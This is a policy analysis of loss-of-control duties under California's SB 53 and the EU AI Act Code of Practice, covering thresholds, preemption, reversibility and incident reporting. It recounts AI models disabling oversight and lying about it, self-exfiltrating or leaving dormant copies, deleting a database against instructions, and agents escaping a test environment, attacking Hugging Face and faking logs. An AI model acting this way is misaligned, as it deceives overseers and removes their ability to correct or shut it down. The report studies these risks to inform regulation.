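# Loss of control in California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice: what developers must do before release

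## What are SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, and whom do they bind?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice set rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models. SB 53 is a state law that has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding EU law. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, one of three, covers the most advanced models.

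Both texts name loss of control as a harm that developers must manage. Their wording differs, but the phrase roughly means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Some forms of this harm might be irreversible, so the most important duties are those a developer must meet before the harm occurs, especially before it releases a model.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that make it up. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California and the EU both use it as a rough stand-in for a model's capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without release, for example to write software or run experiments.

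### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. The state Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while the country lacks a comprehensive federal framework.

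SB 53 applies to frontier developers, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a foundation model (a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This total includes later training by the developer. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute. The definition does not require a head office in California.

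Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Investment and model size don't count toward this threshold, so a start-up that has raised billions but sold almost nothing falls below it. The parent company's revenue does count, so a small laboratory can be a large frontier developer if the company that controls it earns enough.

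Most of SB 53's obligations fall on large developers. Its central concept is catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (a public document on how the company manages catastrophic risk) | None | Write it, publish it, comply with it, review it every year |
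| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model, before or at deployment | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions on use | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | None | Send the state summaries of any assessments, every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
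| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Honesty | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, and none about its compliance with its own framework |
| Staff who report dangers | No gagging and no retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |

The civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. This leaves a considerable gap in enforcement against smaller companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations but have annual revenue below $500 million. They have duties under the law but face no civil penalty under this part of it for ignoring them, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

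The main state bodies are the Office of Emergency Services, which is California's emergency management agency, and the Attorney General. The Office receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries on internal use. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General receives reports from employees and is the only official who can sue for the civil penalties. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, including the compute and revenue thresholds, but only the legislature can change them. The statute gives none of these bodies the power to license a model or hold up its release.

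### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. How long it stays in force therefore depends partly on the federal government. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry have been trying to get rid of state AI laws, but as of early December 2026 none of these attempts had changed SB 53's legal force.

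Congress has considered blocking state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. She did so in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

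The Justice Department's task force cannot repeal state laws. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by lawyers at Baker Botts, points out that its creation alone does not change companies' obligations. The Commerce Department must first refer a state law to the task force, and any effect depends on further steps after that. The White House added a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement about preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the order, the framework and the proposed statement are not statutes.

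The court cases that have drawn attention concern other laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI Act. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) identifies the act as the only state AI law that the executive order singled out. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled. xAI has also sued California over AB 2013, a training-data disclosure law. That case had reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, when Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

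The federal proposal that overlaps most with SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from creating new substantive duties for AI developers on three subjects that SB 53 covers to some degree: transparency about risks, outside audits and the reporting of incidents. Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. Her new version would displace only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so SB 53 would survive wherever it is stricter. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take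 Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over this loss of control on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 does not prevent such a suit, because its duties add to those under other laws. A developer that complies with SB 53 can therefore still be liable under other California laws.

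### The AI Act and the Code

The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies it. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly to companies in every member state and to foreign companies that place models on the EU market. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model duties on documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than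 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold.

Article 55 does not explain how to assess risks or when a mitigation is good enough. The Code fills in that detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories to the Safety and Security chapter must always assess. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu,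 says the Code is meant to serve until European standards come into effect.

Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. The Code does not bind anyone who has not signed it, and it states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A signatory could therefore follow every measure and still, in principle, breach Article 55. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and a more predictable relationship with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

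### Who has signed, and what the others must do

As of early September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

The list does not show which chapters each of the 21 signatories signed. This matters mainly for the small firms because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk need not sign the Safety and Security chapter. A small company can therefore be on the list without having accepted any duties about loss of control.

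Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed the EU Code. It had declined by the time the Commission released the first names, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either. There is no deadline, so any of them could still sign.

A company that has a systemic-risk model but does not sign the Code still owes the duties in Article 55. It must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses. It also gives up the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) mentions. In practice, the Code may still serve as the benchmark for non-signatories. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reads the AI Office's first information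 requests as a sign that it expects companies either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Those requests went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules and fine providers. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must address. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

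The Digital Omnibus, a recent change to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, mostly does not affect the duties on general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to late 2027 and 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still gives August 2025 as the start of the duties on general-purpose models and August 2026 as the start of the power to fine.

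### Where the two regimes overlap

The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, and Article 51 has no revenue test. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and placed on the EU market is presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act, so its developer must comply with Article 55. SB 53 does not cover that model. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must meet all of Article 55's requirements in Europe. In California it must publish the short transparency report, report incidents, be honest and treat whistleblowers fairly, but it does not need a framework. Only a company that exceeds 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and also sells in Europe, has the full set of duties under both regimes.

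| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
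| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan outlines a version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws standing |

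## Can a loss of control over an AI model be undone?

Whether a loss of control can be undone depends partly on how the term is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses it only for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Both definitions exclude an incident that a developer ends in an afternoon, so any loss of control that meets them is more or less bound to be hard to reverse. The looser meaning, that people can no longer reliably control a model, covers anything from a coding assistant that ignores an instruction to human extinction, and leaves open how much of the loss people could undo.

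Recall means taking a model back from those who have or use it. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can do this by cutting off access. Once other people or machines hold the weights, recall also requires retrieval, or finding and deleting every copy. Repair means fixing the damage the model has done. A developer can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, deleting a model doesn't restore the files it wiped, and a company can recover fully from a model's attack while copies of the model are still circulating.

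### Four cases

| Case | Can the developer withdraw access? | Can anyone retrieve every copy? | Can anyone repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model misbehaves and its developer switches it off | Yes | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights | Depends on what the model did first |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | No | No | Depends on what people do with the model |
| A model copies itself to outside machines | Only on machines the developer controls | Perhaps, but nobody could be sure | Depends on what the copies do, and on what it costs to stop them |
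| Critical services come to depend on a model | Yes, but doing so causes harm | Yes, if the model is hosted | Usually, at a cost that grows over time |

Customers use a hosted model over the internet, while the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can cut off every user at once, or give them all a corrected version. It can therefore recall and retrieve the model, but that doesn't repair harm the model has already done. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions a coding agent that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Such agents are easy to stop. A company with a backup can restore its database, and a shop may refund the purchase.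 But if an agent publishes patients' medical records, switching it off won't make them private again.

All this assumes that the developer notices the problem and that the off switch works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about what they had done. It also assumes that nobody else has the weights. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, but the same report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A theft would leave the developer in much the same position as publishing the weights.

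Anyone can download openly published weights. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users but doesn't affect copies already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can't make anyone install a safer version, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Researchers are working on ways to trace copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists methods for identifying a variant's base model, as well as watermarks in the weights that are meant to survive modification. Making such watermarks robust is still an open problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even a perfect watermark would only show that a copy exists, and someone would still have to get the copy deleted.

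Publishing weights isn't itself harmful, however. A weak model can circulate forever without hurting anyone, and publication lets outside researchers look for flaws and people with little money adapt the model to their needs. But the developer gives up the ability to respond if the model turns out to be dangerous, which matters more as open models improve. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to misuse.

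The developer therefore has to do most of its work before publication. It can give auditors full access, or release the model to progressively larger groups and watch what happens. It can also remove harmful material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that this is ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added after training, although the model may lose some useful abilities.

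A model that copies its own weights to outside machines (self-exfiltration) creates a similar problem, except that nobody chose to release it and possibly nobody knows where the copies are. If one copy is on a rented server, the cloud company can probably delete it, but confirming that no other copies exist is much harder. A large model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run, but its weights can sit unused on ordinary storage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once people relax their countermeasures.

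Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralisation and recovery. Containment stops the system from operating freely by cutting it off from the infrastructure it needs, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes the threat, and has to come before anyone lifts containment. Recovery deals with the damage, including damage from the response itself. For the mildest class of incident, containment means closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. For the most severe, it means shutting down power and production infrastructure and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

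*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers what a government could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The options include a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics over a wide area. Either option might stop every running copy of the AI but cause a second disaster that the government would then have to repair.

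Evidence on whether models can copy themselves in this way is limited and quickly goes out of date. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that current models could not reliably replicate themselves, partly because they struggled to pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers. The replication scores in the report are weak evidence about today's models because they come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both long superseded.

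Dependence is a different problem. Suppose a country's hospitals have run their scheduling, prescriptions and diagnosis on one hosted model for ten years. The developer still holds all the weights and can turn the model off, but patients would die if it did. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. People may also lose the skills they would need to work without the model. In a clinical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

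A hospital that has lost control by depending on an AI model can, in principle, regain most of it by retraining staff and building a fallback system. But this costs more the longer the dependence lasts, and there may be no single moment when anyone notices that control has been lost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods, recommends regular audits to find controls that have become inadequate but haven't yet failed.

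### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They graded these by severity, meaning how many people a scenario affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. They ended up with three grades:

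- Deviation covers limited harm that is easy to contain, such as the deleted database. The authors don't regard this as loss of control, and none of the 12 scenarios is this mild.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain. Eight scenarios belong here, including engineered pandemics, a large war and attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Strict loss of control covers permanent harm on the largest scale. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

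The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. This figure comes from a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. It's close to SB 53's figure of $1 billion, although that covers only property damage.

The graph shows each scenario's cost on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated as 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10^14). A score of 100 represents $550 trillion, the estimated cost of extinction. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the cheapest scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Extinction costs more than 18,000 times as much as that scenario but scores only 29 points higher, so the graph makes the gap look much smaller than it is.

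The graph also shows less about irreversibility than it seems to. The paper uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the graph can't distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting one that costs the same. The paper also defines persistence by whether the harm can be interrupted, not whether the damage can be repaired. It compares interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through, without standing the fallen ones back up. An engineered pandemic that doctors eventually brought under control would therefore count as a bounded loss, even though the deaths it caused couldn't be undone.

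Gruetzemacher uses a simpler division, taken from the International AI Safety Report's definition, between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. He treats this boundary as movable. If the hardware of autonomous machines required cryptographic authorisation, and people could physically shut down energy infrastructure, some impossible cases would become extremely costly ones. Whether a loss is reversible would then depend on what people had built beforehand as well as on the model.

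The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs instead of outcomes. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that support the same conclusion. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few options for containment.

None of these accounts gives a probability for any particular scenario, but Stix and colleagues argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely. Companies and governments have strong incentives to give AI systems more access and more important work, and even a system without harmful goals can malfunction. This seems plausible, but the conclusion has no timeframe, so it is of little use to a developer assessing a model it plans to release next month.

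The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a wide split among experts. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider loss of control increasingly plausible. They warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough to contain an AI system, and that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

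### The argument from irreversibility

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, listed an irreversible loss of human control among the risks of more autonomous AI. The argument for acting in advance goes roughly like this:

1. A loss of control over an AI model could cause harm that nobody can repair.
2. Measures taken after a harm, such as fixes, compensation and new rules, help by repairing it or by preventing the next one.
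3. If nobody can repair the harm, these measures do nothing for the people who have already suffered it. In the extreme case there is nobody left to benefit from the lessons.
4. So protection against this kind of harm has to come before it happens.

The first premise is only that a model can cause deaths, which a reader can accept without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Because this premise establishes only that such harm is possible, the argument by itself doesn't show how much protection is justified.

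The second premise leaves out deterrence. A company that expects to pay for damage afterwards has a reason to be careful now, but only up to the amount it can lose. A company worth $10 billion loses at most $10 billion whether it causes $10 billion or $10 trillion in damage, so fines and lawsuits give it too little reason to prevent the larger harm.

Losing control of an AI model and suffering harm from it are separate events, so duties before release are not the only protection that could work. If an agent escapes from a test environment on Monday but would do nothing irreparable until Friday, its developer can still prevent that harm by shutting it down on Wednesday. But a quick response requires preparation before the accident. Somani and colleagues want developers to set escalation procedures and rehearse them. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading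 on a stock exchange, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that developers have dealt with the losses of control that have happened so far. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) takes this view of the summer 2026 incidents, in which models from several developers got into outside systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the incidents at Level 2 of its scale, far from the point where correction stops working.

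This is good evidence that some losses of control can be reversed, but much weaker evidence about more capable models. People contained these systems partly because the systems weren't good at avoiding containment, and future models may be better at it. A record of successful recoveries also leaves out any case from which nobody recovered. Even containing an incident may not repair the harm, since whatever a model learned or leaked before the shutdown may remain in other people's hands.

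Others dispute that loss of control would ever be permanent, because monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour or because AI systems may always need data centres and electricity that people can cut off. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. If that optimism is justified, a society with good defences could survive mistakes by developers that would otherwise be fatal.

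But most of those defences don't exist yet, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence that measures to make society more resilient to AI are effective. Optimism about future defences is a reason to build them, but it is limited comfort to a developer that has to decide now. The argument also holds when extinction isn't at stake, because a bounded loss that killed thousands of people would be irreparable for them.

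The most practical objection is that caution means giving up benefits. A model kept out of hospitals or power grids can do no good there. Keeping weights private shuts out researchers and poorer users, and may achieve little if a similar model is already public. But a series of releases that each add a little risk can together increase it a lot. Prevention will also sometimes fail. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life and argues for investing in resilience.

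The costs are a good reason to match precautions to what a model can do, but not a reason to wait for harm to occur. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, responds similarly to the Trump administration's preference for innovation over regulation, arguing that pursuing innovation doesn't remove the need to assess risks and prepare for them. Some precautions are also a fairly small burden. Testing a model before publishing its weights delays publication, but if the developer discovers the danger a week after publishing them, it can't get them back.

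### Which losses are irreversible

Loss of control over an AI model can sometimes be undone. A developer can recall a hosted model completely, and can often repair the damage it did. People can reverse their dependence on a model while they still have the skills and equipment to manage without it. Publishing weights is irreversible once others have copied them, even if no harm follows. Self-exfiltration may be reversible early on, but the developer could rarely be certain that it had found every copy. Deaths, leaked secrets and extinction are irreversible in all four cases.

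The last good chance to act also differs. For open weights, it is just before publication. For dependence, it comes when a hospital or grid operator decides whether to keep a fallback, possibly years after release. For self-exfiltration, it comes before the model has both the ability to copy itself and access to an outside network. A model can gain both during training or testing, so a duty that begins at release could come too late.

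## How do the two texts define loss of control?

SB 53 defines the harm as deaths, injuries and property damage, and treats a model's evasion of control as one of three ways they could come about. The Code of Practice defines the harm as the loss of control itself, with no minimum number of casualties. A model that copies itself to an outside server and hurts nobody therefore fits the Code's definition. Under SB 53, the escape is mainly evidence that deaths, injuries or property damage could follow.

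### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 uses the words "loss of control" without defining them. They appear in the legislature's findings, next to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and in the list of incidents that developers must report. Most of the law's duties depend instead on the definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a risk is catastrophic if it meets five conditions:

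1. It is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity would materially contribute to the harm.
4. The harm is large enough: it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or it costs over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
5. The harm arises from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

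The first condition is vague because the statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material" and sets no minimum probability. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would anticipate it, and material if it is serious enough to affect a decision. If a company estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model would escape and kill 100 people, it might call the risk immaterial. The Attorney General might disagree, and the law contains no figure to settle the dispute. A developer would have difficulty arguing that loss of control in general is unforeseeable, since the legislature foresaw it in its own findings, but could still argue that a particular model isn't capable of it.

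The model can be one of several causes of the harm. If a model escapes onto a hospital's network and patients die partly because the hospital had no backup, the developer's activity may still have contributed materially. The word "storage" extends the definition to a model that nobody is running, such as one whose weights sit on a badly protected server.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together towards the threshold of more than 50 people, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. People and property are separate tests, so an incident that kills 50 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. Property can be intangible, which may include things like data, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold, even if it follows a model's escape.

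The statute doesn't define "single incident" either. A thousand unrelated accidents that cost $2 million each add up to $2 billion, but each falls far below the threshold. It's less clear how to count the damage if a model escapes once and then attacks dozens of companies over six months. A court could treat the escape and all the attacks as one incident, or treat each attack separately. Courts don't have to accept the first reading, but it seems better because one escape led to all the damage and the act includes an instruction to construe it liberally.

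"Evading" suggests that the model has to do something. A model evades control if it avoids its developer's monitoring or copies itself to a server the developer can't reach. A model that keeps running because someone wired the off switch incorrectly doesn't obviously evade control. The pathway for unsupervised conduct covers some cases without evasion. If a bank gives an agent free use of its systems and the agent steals from customers, the agent may not have evaded anyone, but its conduct would be theft if a human did it. However, theft and murder normally depend on a person's state of mind, and the statute doesn't explain how to apply that to a model.

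SB 53 therefore treats evasion as a possible cause of harm, not as harm in itself. Suppose two models evade their developers' monitoring. One operates the valves at a chemical works, where a leak could kill hundreds of people, and the other plays chess on an isolated computer. Only the first presents a catastrophic risk, although both have escaped control to the same extent.

However, a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone has been harmed. If a model escapes without causing harm, its developer may learn that a similar escape could later kill people. That makes the risk more foreseeable, and the developer can't dismiss it merely because the first escape was harmless.

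SB 53 also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is already publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion mostly concerns weapons advice and has little to do with loss of control. The second, for lawful activity of the federal government, could matter more. If a federal agency lost control of a frontier model that it was using lawfully, the developer could argue that the risk fell outside the definition. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. It excludes little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. Without that condition, the third exclusion would be very broad, since AI agents always run inside other software that gives them access to tools and files.

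Earlier versions of the bill had wider definitions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, lists changes that legislators made in response to opponents. They merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk, added exemptions such as the one for share values, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

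Legislators also dropped provisions on shutdown. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to maintain a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a weaker proposal, which would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The enacted law has neither requirement. The omission is notable because the ability to shut a model down is central to the European definition.

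### Critical safety incidents

Catastrophic risk looks ahead to what might happen. A critical safety incident has already happened, and there are four kinds:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
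| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The threshold for a loss-of-control incident is much lower than for catastrophic risk. One injured person is enough, and the injury needn't be serious. For example, if a warehouse robot running on a frontier model ignores its operators and breaks a worker's wrist, the developer may have to report a critical safety incident.

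A developer can have to report a loss of control that causes an injury as minor as a broken wrist, but property damage doesn't count in this category. If a model escapes and destroys $900 million of data without injuring anyone, the damage is too small to be a materialised catastrophic risk, and the event isn't a loss-of-control incident because nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report it only if the deception category applied.

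It's also unclear whether "loss of control" in this list means the same as evading control or includes malfunctions in which the model evades nobody. As of May 2026, the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, listed the reports due but didn't explain what counts as a critical safety incident. The legislature used different words in the same section, so it may have meant different things, which favours the wider reading.

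Deception is the only category that can apply before anyone suffers harm, so it matters most for catching a loss of control early. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, not just a customer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply here too.

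In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, applied this to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the agents might just have used every available means to complete their task. They thought the evaluation exception arguably didn't apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to elicit deception. The hardest condition to meet, in their view, was increased catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial harm and injured nobody.

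A state official said on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Independent investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding strengthens the argument that the agents were deceptive, but it doesn't settle whether the deception demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that a developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception or increased the danger to the public without investigating it. Reports are meant to produce that information, but under SB 53 the duty to report applies only once the developer has it. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with other unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. Their criticism also applies to New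 York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define critical safety incidents the same way SB 53 does.

SB 53 leaves out a model that has escaped to somewhere its developer can't reach. It is reasonable to exclude minor incidents, because models misbehave constantly in small ways and an agency that received a report every time might miss the serious ones. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But that doesn't explain why the law leaves out escapes, which are rare enough that reporting them wouldn't overwhelm the agency, and which the state could learn of while there was still time to act. OpenAI wants SB 53 widened to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI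 calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

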